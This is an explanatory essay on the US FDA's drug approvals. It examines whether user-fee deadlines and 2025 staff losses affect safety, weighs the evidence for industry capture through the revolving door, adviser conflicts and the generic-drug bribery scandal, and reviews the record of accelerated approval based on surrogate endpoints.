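Carpenter suspected that the deadlines themselves caused harm, because reviewers hurrying to meet a drug's goal date might miss a danger or write a poor label. In March 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the 313 drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 2004. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry.

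The FDA had approved 97 of the drugs within two months of the deadline, and 14 of these (14%) ran into such trouble, compared with 3% of the other 216. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes Carpenter as conceding that nobody could point to a case and say that "an extra two months would have made the difference". He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring.

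The FDA disputed the data at once. Its officials could not reproduce the numbers, and one argued that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, the share was less than a third. The two sides may have been using different deadlines, because a firm that resubmits a rejected application gets a new goal date. CTV News reported that the FDA's own figures also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Withdrawals are so rare that even a real difference would be hard to detect.

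That July, Carpenter published a correction. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of them too.

| | Drugs approved near the deadline | Serious safety problems | Other drugs | Serious safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| July 2008 | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the revised figures cut the ratio from more than four to about three. A gap of that size would still arise by chance only about 1% of the time. It is less clear that the deadlines caused it. Reviewers may use all the available time on the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would cause more trouble under any timetable. But the hardest cases of all should be the ones that ran past the deadline, and Carpenter put those in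 the comparison group.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, comparing decisions under the deadlines with decisions from before 1992. They found that approvals had begun to pile up just before the goal date, and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One possible cause, suggested by records of advisory committee meetings, is that the FDA and the firm settle the label and the plans for managing risks near the end of a review, and this work may suffer when time is short.

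In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other factors that might explain the result. They found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the first study, so the agency had an interest in this result, just as Carpenter had an interest in defending his own.

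Reviewers also rush when no deadline requires it. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that regulators issued 18.64% of approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. The researchers concluded that officials like to finish pending work before these dates, and the December rush was bigger in years when approvals had been running low. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisation and death, even after the researchers allowed for the disease, the year and the drug's novelty. They estimated that the rushes led to between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year. They could not measure how much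 the same approvals helped patients, so they did not claim that the rushes did net harm.

Approvals do bunch before deadlines, and the FDA's own officials accepted this. The link with later harm is plausible but disputed, and if it is real it involves few drugs. Ten extra percentage points on 88 drugs is about nine more drugs with serious problems in 13 years, while patients got most of the 314 drugs sooner. Nine dangerous drugs could still do enormous damage if millions of people took them. If hurried labels are the main cause, the FDA could fix the problem and keep the deadlines by settling the terms of approval earlier. It has partly moved to do this. Under the current agreement, it aims to notify firms of required postmarketing studies six weeks before the goal date for priority drugs and eight weeks before for standard ones.

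### Fewer reviewers in 2025

The fees were supposed to guarantee that the FDA had enough reviewers, but the government can cut the agency's staff while firms keep paying. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off FDA employees, and many others retired or resigned. Between July and September the centre that reviews most drugs lost 746 people and gained six. The centre for vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products lost 194 and gained four. These losses exceeded the net hiring of 2023 and 2024. According to the FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*, the agency made no hires towards the fee programme's 2025 and 2026 targets from April to December 2025.

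In June 2025 the FDA told KalVista Pharmaceuticals that it would miss the goal date for deciding on a drug for hereditary angioedema, a genetic disorder that causes dangerous attacks of swelling. The agency cited its "heavy workload and limited resources" and expected to decide about four weeks late. Axios' *DOGE cuts cause FDA to delay decision on hereditary disease drug* said the delay was apparently the first caused by the agency's staff cuts, though one analyst warned against reading a trend into a single case.

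Counts for the rest of the year seem to contradict one another. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found a clear rise in missed goal dates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). The news outlet Endpoints found almost no missed dates among the year's new drugs, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), by the consulting firm The FDA Group. That article also reports a later RBC analysis.

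| Reported by | What the analysts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review, from RBC | Goal dates, July to September 2025 | 11% missed, against an average of 4% |
| The FDA Group, from RBC | Approvals of new drugs and new uses, July to December 2025 | 78% on time, against the usual 85–90% |
| The FDA Group, from Endpoints | 53 novel drugs approved in 2025 | Two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application |
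| FDA | Novel drugs submitted in fiscal 2025 and decided by 30 September | All 22 on time |

Endpoints used a looser test than RBC. A standard review should end ten months after the FDA accepts the application, so a drug like KalVista's could miss its goal by four weeks and still pass Endpoints' test because it was approved in under 12 months. A priority drug could be almost six months late and still pass. Endpoints also counted only drugs that the FDA had approved. If an application was overdue and still waiting at the end of December, RBC counted it as a missed date, but Endpoints left it out. GAO's average for the 1975 applications looked too good for the same reason.

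The figures also cover different periods. If the FDA missed 11% of its dates in one quarter and the usual 4% in the other three, it missed about 6% over the year. That would be about three of 53 drugs, too few to change the overall conclusion. RBC's second figure, which looks more alarming, may count refusals as well as late decisions, since the bank's normal rate of 85–90% is close to the 87% of applications that the FDA had usually approved.

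The FDA's perfect on-time record covers only the first 22 decisions on 69 applications, and the quickest decisions come first. The applications from fiscal 2024 are more informative. The agency met its deadline for 65 of 69 novel drugs, and four more decisions were not yet due.

The FDA was still meeting most of its goal dates in 2025, but by autumn it was missing more than usual. RBC blamed short staffing, leadership changes and a backlog of inspections. These counts don't show the full effect of the staff losses, because many of the drugs approved in 2025 had gone through most of their review before the departures peaked. A standard application for a novel drug submitted in October 2025 had a goal date in October 2026.

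The agency had still not recovered by November 2026. It had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with. It also had no permanent commissioner.

### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA and the industry finished their technical talks in May 2026, and the agency published the proposed agreement in August. It would run from fiscal 2028 to 2032 and leave the goals for reviewing new drugs unchanged. It would also reserve fee money for rebuilding the review staff to its fiscal 2025 level (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Both main trade associations supported the agreement.

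Some of the changes address refusals. Factory and manufacturing problems accounted for about 40% of complete response letters in 2025, up from 29% the year before, and problems at one Indiana plant led to several of them. Under the proposal, a firm whose factory fails an inspection could meet the FDA to discuss repairs before the decision is due, and the agency could extend the goal date once, by three months. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) also describes a plan to answer firms' questions about the design of their main trials more quickly, before the trials begin. That could matter more than a faster review, because the trials take several years and the goal dates don't shorten them.

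Other terms would halve the application fee for a firm that had run an early trial in the United States and limit the small-business waiver to American companies. Both the fee changes and the renewal itself need legislation. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so the next Congress may want different terms. The current authority ends on 30 September 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the FDA will have to rely on a reserve meant to cover 10 to 14 weeks.

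## Has the drug industry captured the FDA?

Drug firms pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews and negotiate the deadlines for them. They also hire many of its former officials and pay some of its outside advisers as consultants. Critics conclude that the industry has captured the agency, but they use "capture" to mean anything from bribery to ordinary lobbying, so whether they are right depends heavily on the definition.

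### What would prove capture?

Most writers trace the theory of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and has the state run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms often want protection from new competitors more than cash. For example, import quotas that benefited American oil refiners cost the country $5 billion a year. A subsidy could have been worth as much to the refiners at half the cost, but they preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer.

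Stigler thought researchers should work out a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits somebody. A rule requiring clean factories helps firms that already have clean factories, even if they had nothing to do with it. They define regulatory capture as the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore show:

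1. what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for evidence to prove the account wrong;
2. that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
3. that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People disagree about what the public interest is, but Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could define it by the aims Congress has written into law. For drugs, these include substantial evidence that a product works, proof that it is safe, and a label that doesn't mislead. Since 1992 Congress has also wanted prompt decisions.

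Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, regulation still does more good than harm, though industry influence makes it worse. They also distinguish the capture Stigler described, which keeps competitors out, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They concede that their demand for proof of intent may lead researchers to miss some real cases.

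### Reviewers who leave for industry

FDA reviewers who hope to work for a drug company may be reluctant to antagonize one. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, used LinkedIn, PubMed and other public records to trace the careers of 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the agency between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 had left the agency and that 15 of those, or 58%, later worked or consulted for the industry. Those 15 were 27% of all the reviewers studied. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers couldn't find later jobs for everyone, so the true share may be higher.

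The two doctors questioned whether such reviewers always act in the public interest (Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*). Prasad, who became head of the FDA's centre for biological products in 2025, said in a Q&A with *The Scientist* that the prospect of an industry job might make reviewers "want to be agreeable". But the study found no impropriety and did not examine the reviewers' decisions.

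The study therefore shows that the temptation is common, but not whether it changed any approval. Specialists in cancer trials have few employers to choose from apart from hospitals, universities and drug firms, so many would end up in industry even if they had been strict reviewers. Strictness might help them get hired, since a firm preparing an application will pay for someone who can predict a tough reviewer's objections. A better study would compare reviewers who later joined the industry with colleagues who handled similar drugs but stayed out of it, to see whether the first group approved more drugs or asked for less data.

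The journalist Charles Piller reported in Science in 2018 that, of 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left the FDA, 11 were employed by or consulting for companies they had recently regulated. Such moves are more worrying than moves to the industry in general, because a reviewer can see which company might return a favour. But Piller's figures don't show that any reviewer did a company a favour.

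Every FDA commissioner since 2000 had gone on to work for industry by July 2024, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights "critical loophole" in the revolving door*. During the 2025 layoffs, BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring 'Revolving Door' Debate Front and Center* noted the exits of Patrizia Cavazzoni, head of the drug centre, and Peter Marks, head of the biologics centre. Cavazzoni became Pfizer's chief medical officer, and Marks later joined Eli Lilly.

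The law restricts former officials from lobbying their old agency, but not from all work meant to influence it. In internal emails that The BMJ obtained, FDA ethics staff told two officials leaving for Moderna that they could still work "behind the scenes" to influence the agency. Both had worked on Covid vaccine approvals. An FDA spokesperson replied that such work is not necessarily lobbying. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, thought the ethics staff were probably just doing their job, but that the rule helped large drug firms and hurt the public. The emails are good evidence that firms can legally use former officials' inside knowledge, but they don't show that any decision changed as a result.

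### The OxyContin label

Critics of the revolving door often cite Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma. The FDA approved it in December 1995, a little under a year after Purdue applied, an ordinary time for a review. The label included the claim that the tablets' delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had run no study to show this. The wording became central to the company's marketing, as Doshi (2023) recounts in The BMJ.

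People who wanted the whole dose at once soon learned to crush the tablets. In 2001 the FDA removed the sentence from the label and added a black box warning. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and admitted that some employees had promoted it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids.

By then Wright had left the FDA, worked briefly at another drug firm, and joined Purdue within about three years of the approval. Purdue reportedly paid him nearly $400,000 in his first year. According to a confidential 2006 Justice Department memo that later became public, Purdue employees rented a room near Wright's office during the review and spent several days helping him write his assessments of the company's data.

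The untested claim on the label departed from the standard Congress set and plainly helped Purdue. The evidence that Purdue caused the departure is less complete. Accounts differ on who wrote the sentence. FDA officials later told GAO that they had expected a slow-release drug to be less attractive to abusers, partly because they had seen little abuse of an older slow-release morphine. Purdue also can't have liked Wright's conclusion that the company had shown no significant advantage over existing treatment except less frequent dosing, or his review's advice to limit competitive promotion.

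Nobody has proved that Purdue promised Wright a job while he was reviewing its drug, and prosecutors never charged him. The help with his assessments is more damaging than the job, because it came before the decision and let Purdue influence the document in which the FDA was supposed to judge its evidence. The case is strong evidence of improper closeness and a plausible example of corrosive capture. It is hard to say how much the sentence on the label added to the opioid epidemic, because Purdue's sales staff made claims that went well beyond the label.

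### Do conflicted advisers change the vote?

Outside experts on advisory committees often have financial ties to drug firms. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant declared a conflict. When each person was counted once for every meeting they attended, 28% of attendances involved a conflict, yet only 1% of members' attendances ended in a recusal. Of the consulting ties with a stated value, 19% were worth more than $10,000.

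To see whether conflicts affected votes, Lurie and colleagues compared members with and without them at the same meetings. Pham-Kanter (2014) did a larger study of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the drug's maker, or "sponsor", from those who also had ties to its competitors. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) compared the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict with a broader one.

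| Study | Type of tie | Voting compared with members without that tie |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Any firm affected by the vote | 10% more likely to support the drug |
| Lurie and colleagues | A competitor | 20% more likely |
| Lurie and colleagues | The sponsor | 26% less likely, but possibly by chance |
| Pham-Kanter | The sponsor only | Odds of supporting it 1.49 times as high |
| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor and competitors | Odds 1.16 times as high, possibly by chance |
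| Pham-Kanter | Advisory board of the sponsor only | Odds 4.97 times as high |
| Cooper and Golec | Conflicts as the FDA defines them | Slightly more likely to support approval |
| Cooper and Golec | Conflicts defined more broadly | Less likely |

Financial self-interest doesn't easily explain the results from Lurie and colleagues, because a member paid by a competitor should want the new drug to fail. The researchers suggest that any industry tie may indicate a generally favourable attitude to drug firms. They had only 11 usable meetings for studying ties to the sponsor, far too few to rule out a bias. Pham-Kanter did find one in a larger sample, but only among members with no ties to competitors.

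The effects are smaller than they look because these are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of supporting a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that to about 69%, and 4.97 raises it to about 88%. About 13% of members typically had a conflict, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). On a panel of 12, that is one or two people. Even if all of them had ties only to the sponsor, the sponsor would gain about a seventh of a vote on average. That can decide a close vote but would rarely matter otherwise.

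Lurie and colleagues also recalculated the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the result didn't change at any of them. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because many votes were unanimous. Removing three members from a 12–0 vote cuts the margin from 12 to nine whether or not they were biased.

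The most famous case fell a few weeks outside the study period. In February 2005 a panel considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should be on the market despite their risks to the heart. Advisers who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for those without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended removing two of the three drugs. But that April the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw one of those two, Bextra. So conflicts of interest can change a panel's recommendation without determining what the FDA does.

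None of these studies can fully separate the effect of money from the reasons firms choose particular advisers. A company is likely to pick doctors for its advisory board who already think well of its drug and would support it without being paid. Excluding such doctors can also leave committees with less expertise. A draft of Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports that members' average expertise fell sharply after Congress effectively barred people with financial conflicts. In 2005 a committee discussed the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. But seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept conflicts to 20% of attendances or fewer, so the FDA can often find independent experts.

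### Payments after the vote, and patients' groups

FDA rules cover ties that advisers have at the time of a meeting or had in the previous year, so a firm could get round them by rewarding a helpful adviser later. To investigate this, Piller (Science, 2018) took 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. He searched federal records for payments and research support they received from 2013 to 2016 from the makers of those drugs or from competitors.

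| Later payments and research support | Advisers |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Up to $10,000 | 26 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 14 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 19 |
| More than $1 million | 7 |

The totals include research money that went to advisers' institutions, so they overstate personal income. One cardiologist with nearly $2 million in such funding said it went to a university for a trial whose data monitoring committee he chaired. He denied that hopes of future payment had influenced his vote, but agreed that they could create bias.

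Piller showed that later payments were common, but not that they were rewards. He examined only drugs the FDA had approved, and didn't test whether advisers who voted yes later earned more than those who voted no. Much of the money came from competitors, who had little reason to reward anyone for supporting a rival's product. Leading specialists are also in demand as consultants whether or not they sit on a committee.

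His findings about earlier payments are a clearer criticism of the FDA. He checked which conflicts the 17 advisers with the most later funding had declared in medical journals around the time of their meetings. Eleven had acknowledged support from competitors, and five of those also had support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties. Some of the advisers said they had told the agency. If so, officials knew about the ties and decided they didn't matter.

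Firms can also influence the people who speak for patients. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) studied 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year, and at 11% the group took money from the sponsor itself. The study did not examine whether these representatives voted differently. Members of the public who speak at meetings do seem more likely to support approval if they have a conflict of interest. The Hospitalist's *FDA can improve disclosure process* describes a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues in which speakers with a conflict, broadly defined, were over eight times as likely to support approval as those without. Many of the speakers with conflicts were probably patients whom the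 drug had helped, and the company had good reason to pay for their travel.

### Fewer committees, and a disputed peptide vote

In 2025 the FDA began to move away from its traditional advisory committees. That April, Commissioner Marty Makary said it would stop drug company employees from serving on them where the law allowed. Industry representatives on drug committees already had no vote, so this did little about voting members' conflicts of interest. Makary also convened "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy, choosing the members without the usual nomination and disclosure process. In September the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop holding committee votes on individual drugs.

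Some of those votes continued. In 2026 the committee for cell and gene therapies considered treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In July a panel narrowly backed broader use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics promote. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little solid evidence they were safe or effective. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS. In September the FDA began a nationwide effort to recruit more scientists and consumer representatives (FDA 2026).

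Using advisory committees less often gives industry fewer chances to influence the FDA, but it also gives independent experts fewer chances to publicly challenge a firm's evidence or the FDA's reading of it. If officials choose panel members case by case, the public also has to trust them not to pick people who will reach the conclusion the officials want.

### What firms gain from negotiating the fees

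A firm pays the same user fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, so the fees don't buy approvals directly. Through the negotiations, firms gain speed, predictability and a say in what the agency counts as good performance.

A faster review alone can be worth far more to a drug company than the $4.3 million application fee. A drug's patents keep running during the review, so each month of delay can cost the company a month of protected sales. For a drug that will sell $1 billion a year, a month of sales is about $83 million, or 19 times the fee.

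The goals in the agreements mostly concern how fast the FDA makes decisions, holds meetings and answers letters. Officials who must report on these goals have a reason to favour them over work that nobody measures. Firms had agreed to pay fees on the understanding that the money would fund reviews, and for ten years the original law barred the FDA from spending it on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. The law also required the agency to keep up its own spending on reviews, and GAO reported in 2002 that other FDA work had lost money and staff as a result. Congress relaxed the limits on using fees for safety monitoring in 2002 and lifted them in 2007.

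Drug firms negotiate the fee system openly, so it is easy to prove that they acted to shape it. It is harder to show that the system moved policy away from the public interest, since patients also benefit from quick decisions and Congress asked for them. Carpenter and three colleagues found in 2003 that review times depended on how many staff the FDA had, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for those staff. The early limits on safety spending are the best evidence of corrosive capture in the fee system, because they helped firms more than patients and the industry had pressed for the money to go to reviews.

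### Refusals and complaints

The FDA also does many things that a captured agency would not. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive in *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA* that capture fails to explain most of the agency's history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its growing powers. Their opposition is strong evidence against the idea that firms acquired drug regulation for their own benefit. It is weaker evidence about the present, because an industry can fight a law and later become comfortable with it.

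The agency also turns down valuable drugs from powerful firms. In April 2007 it refused to approve Merck's painkiller Arcoxia, which was already on sale in more than 60 countries. That June its advisers voted 14–0 against Sanofi's weight-loss drug rimonabant because of psychiatric side effects that included suicidal thoughts, and Sanofi withdrew the application. European regulators had approved rimonabant in 2006 and suspended it in 2008. If large firms controlled the FDA's decisions, these drugs would have been obvious candidates for approval.

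Executives also describe the agency as something to fear. G. Kirk Raab, who ran the biotechnology company Genentech, compared it to a man with a machine gun and concluded that "you better be their friend rather than their enemy", according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. This fear is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls the agency, though it also explains why firms try so hard to win over officials.

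The industry's decades of complaints about delay are weaker evidence against capture, because firms have a reason to complain about any cost, even under a system that suits them overall. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney privately advised a railway president not to try to get the commission that regulated railways abolished, because it satisfied the public and would come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. Public complaints deserve the same caution.

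The evidence suggests weak capture. Industry influence is most plausible in labels, safety monitoring and the choice of advisers, and there is little sign that it has made the FDA worse than having no drug regulator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulators, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and Carpenter put the FDA's regulation of medical devices in that category. But the 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, during which FDA staff worked unusually closely with its maker, shows that drug regulation is at risk too.

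### Bribes for a place in the queue

A captured agency may be slow, even though firms want their drugs approved. The worst corruption scandal in the FDA's modern history occurred in a slow part of the agency, where the delays made bribes worth paying.

After the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made generic copies easier to approve, the FDA's generic drug division received a surge of applications. The first copy to reach the market could take a large share of sales, so a few months' lead over rivals was worth a lot of money. Charles Chang, a chemist who ran one of the review branches, had influence over how quickly applications moved.

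Executives at the generic firm Mylan suspected that Chang, an FDA reviewer, was delaying their applications and favouring their competitors. They hired private detectives, who searched his household rubbish and found signs of gifts from other companies. Mylan took the evidence to John Dingell's House subcommittee in 1988. The next year Chang and two other FDA reviewers pleaded guilty to charges involving illegal payments or gifts. Chang had accepted computer equipment and a trip around the world. Two companies, Par and its subsidiary Quad, also pleaded guilty, and a court later convicted Marvin Seife, the director of the FDA's generic drugs division, of perjury for denying that firms had bought him meals.

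Investigators also uncovered fraud in the testing of generic drugs. To win approval for its copy of the blood-pressure drug Dyazide, the firm Vitarine had to show that the copy reached the bloodstream in the same way as the original, but it tested capsules of the original instead. Another firm, Bolar, also substituted brand-name drugs for its own and paid a $10 million fine in 1991. FDA laboratories then tested thousands of samples of widely used generics and found that nearly all met the required standards. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA power to bar convicted people and companies from the drug approval system.

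The bribery meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. The public interest lay in honest reviews in a fair order, officials departed from it, and companies paid them to. But only a few firms captured one division of the FDA, and the victims included other firms in the same industry. The case doesn't show that bribes put dangerous drugs on the market or that anyone bought the approval of a new drug. The fake test samples suggest that firms didn't fully control their reviewers, since they would not have needed to deceive reviewers they controlled. The case also reflects badly on the FDA's ability to police itself, because a competitor's detectives exposed the corruption.

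An agency can also be both slow and captured, because it does several jobs. It may take years to approve a drug and then be lenient about the label, the advertising or the studies it required after approval. A firm whose drug has been approved benefits from both, because the delay holds up its rivals and the leniency helps it sell. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a related point by Peltzman, that large, established firms can bear the costs of proving a drug safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can.

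Stigler expected delay even where an industry had obtained the regulation it wanted, because government has to follow procedures that private cartels can ignore and officials protect themselves by taking their time. He cited an estimate that federal reviews and the delays they caused made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state.

But a firm can benefit from a delay it did not cause. Slow reviews of generics in the 1980s were worth a great deal to brand-name companies, which kept selling the original drugs without competition. They did not have to bribe anyone to get this benefit. In the criminal cases, generic firms were the ones paying bribes, to get ahead of one another in the queue.

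## What happens when drugs are approved on weak evidence?

Patients as well as firms have pressed the FDA to approve drugs sooner, and people with AIDS did the most to change its rules. In the mid-1980s the disease usually killed within a couple of years of diagnosis. In 1986 researchers stopped the main trial of the first AIDS drug, AZT, ahead of schedule, when 19 patients on placebo had died and only one on AZT. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987, less than four months after the firm applied. But AZT was toxic, its benefits wore off, and other drugs seemed years away.

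### What the AIDS activists won

Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in 1987. When its members blockaded the FDA in October 1988, they demanded that patients get drugs as soon as phase 1 trials had shown that the drugs were reasonably safe. They also demanded places in trials for women and drug users, an end to trials that gave placebos to dying people, and insurance cover for experimental treatment.

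AIDS activists won much of what they had demanded. In October 1988 the FDA published rules that allowed it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2 trials. From 1989 thousands of patients who could not join a trial took the drug ddI through a "parallel track" while the trials continued. Government researchers also gave activists seats on the committees that planned AIDS trials. The FDA approved ddI in 1991, before anyone had shown that it helped patients live longer. It did so mainly because the drug raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

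In December 1992 the FDA made this approach a general rule, called accelerated approval. A firm must show that its drug changes a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, usually while the drug is on sale. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. Neither the law nor the agency defines how likely "reasonably likely" is, as HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) points out. (HHS OIG is the inspector general of the FDA's parent department.)

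Some activists soon had doubts. In 1993 a trial called Concorde reported on 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Those who started AZT at once had higher CD4 counts, but after three years they were no less likely to have died or developed AIDS than those who waited. The next year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA to insist on a large trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. The request infuriated other activists. Saquinavir's class of drugs then proved so effective in combination with older ones that the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half in 1997.

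### How a surrogate endpoint can mislead

A surrogate is useful if changing it reliably changes what happens to the patient. Roughly,

effect on the patient = change in the surrogate × benefit per unit of change + effects by other routes

A trial that measures only the surrogate reveals only the change in it. Researchers have to assume the rest.

Patients can die when drugs are approved on weak evidence, as happened with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. Heart attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and both drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasonably expected them to save lives. When researchers later compared them with placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also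 cause other, fatal rhythm disturbances.

### How often did later trials confirm the benefit?

Two studies give the best overall picture. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) covers every accelerated approval by the FDA's drug centre up to the end of 2021. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 approved uses of drugs in cancer, counting a drug once for each use.

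| | All drugs, 1992–2021 | Cancer uses, 2012–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 278 | 90 |
| Trials completed, or benefit confirmed to the FDA's satisfaction | 50% | 57% |
| Still waiting | 37% | 26% |
| Withdrawn | 13% | 18% |
| Status as of | May 2022 | November 2024 |

Completed trials in the larger group took an average of 48 months, according to RAPS. Of the 104 approvals still waiting, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and twelve years late.

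Withdrawals are also slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 cancer uses withdrawn in the United States by August 2025. The FDA had approved 23 of them based on trials with no comparison group, and those 23 stayed approved for an average of five years. In 2020, for example, the FDA approved Zepzelca for a lung cancer because it shrank tumours in about a third of patients. A later trial failed to show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew that use on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

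More effective drugs tend to move from accelerated to full approval sooner. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, the median time was 2.2 years for cancer uses that lengthened survival and 3.7 years for the others. A firm with a strong result has an incentive to file it at once, while a firm that expects a weak one can keep selling the drug until regulators decide whether it works. Patients may therefore spend more time taking less effective drugs.

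Even a confirmed benefit may be less than patients assume. Of the 51 cancer uses that the FDA moved to full approval, only 25 had evidence of longer survival. For the other 26, the agency again relied on surrogate endpoints. Some of these drugs may still help. Patients can feel better without living longer, and a survival benefit is hard to detect when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug.

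Naci and colleagues also estimated how much early access helped people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and what it cost. About 179,000 of them took these drugs early and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. But three of the 90 uses, in melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, and 41 produced none. Early use cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000–150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per year gained was $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

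These estimates probably overstate the benefit of accelerated approval, because they treat all use before full approval as access that patients would otherwise have missed. A firm that could not sell its drug until the trial ended would probably have finished the trial sooner. When the researchers limited early access to 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell to about $179,000, because the limit also cut the time patients spent on drugs that did not work. On either estimate, accelerated approval has clearly extended some cancer patients' lives, and it would give better value if confirmatory trials were finished promptly.

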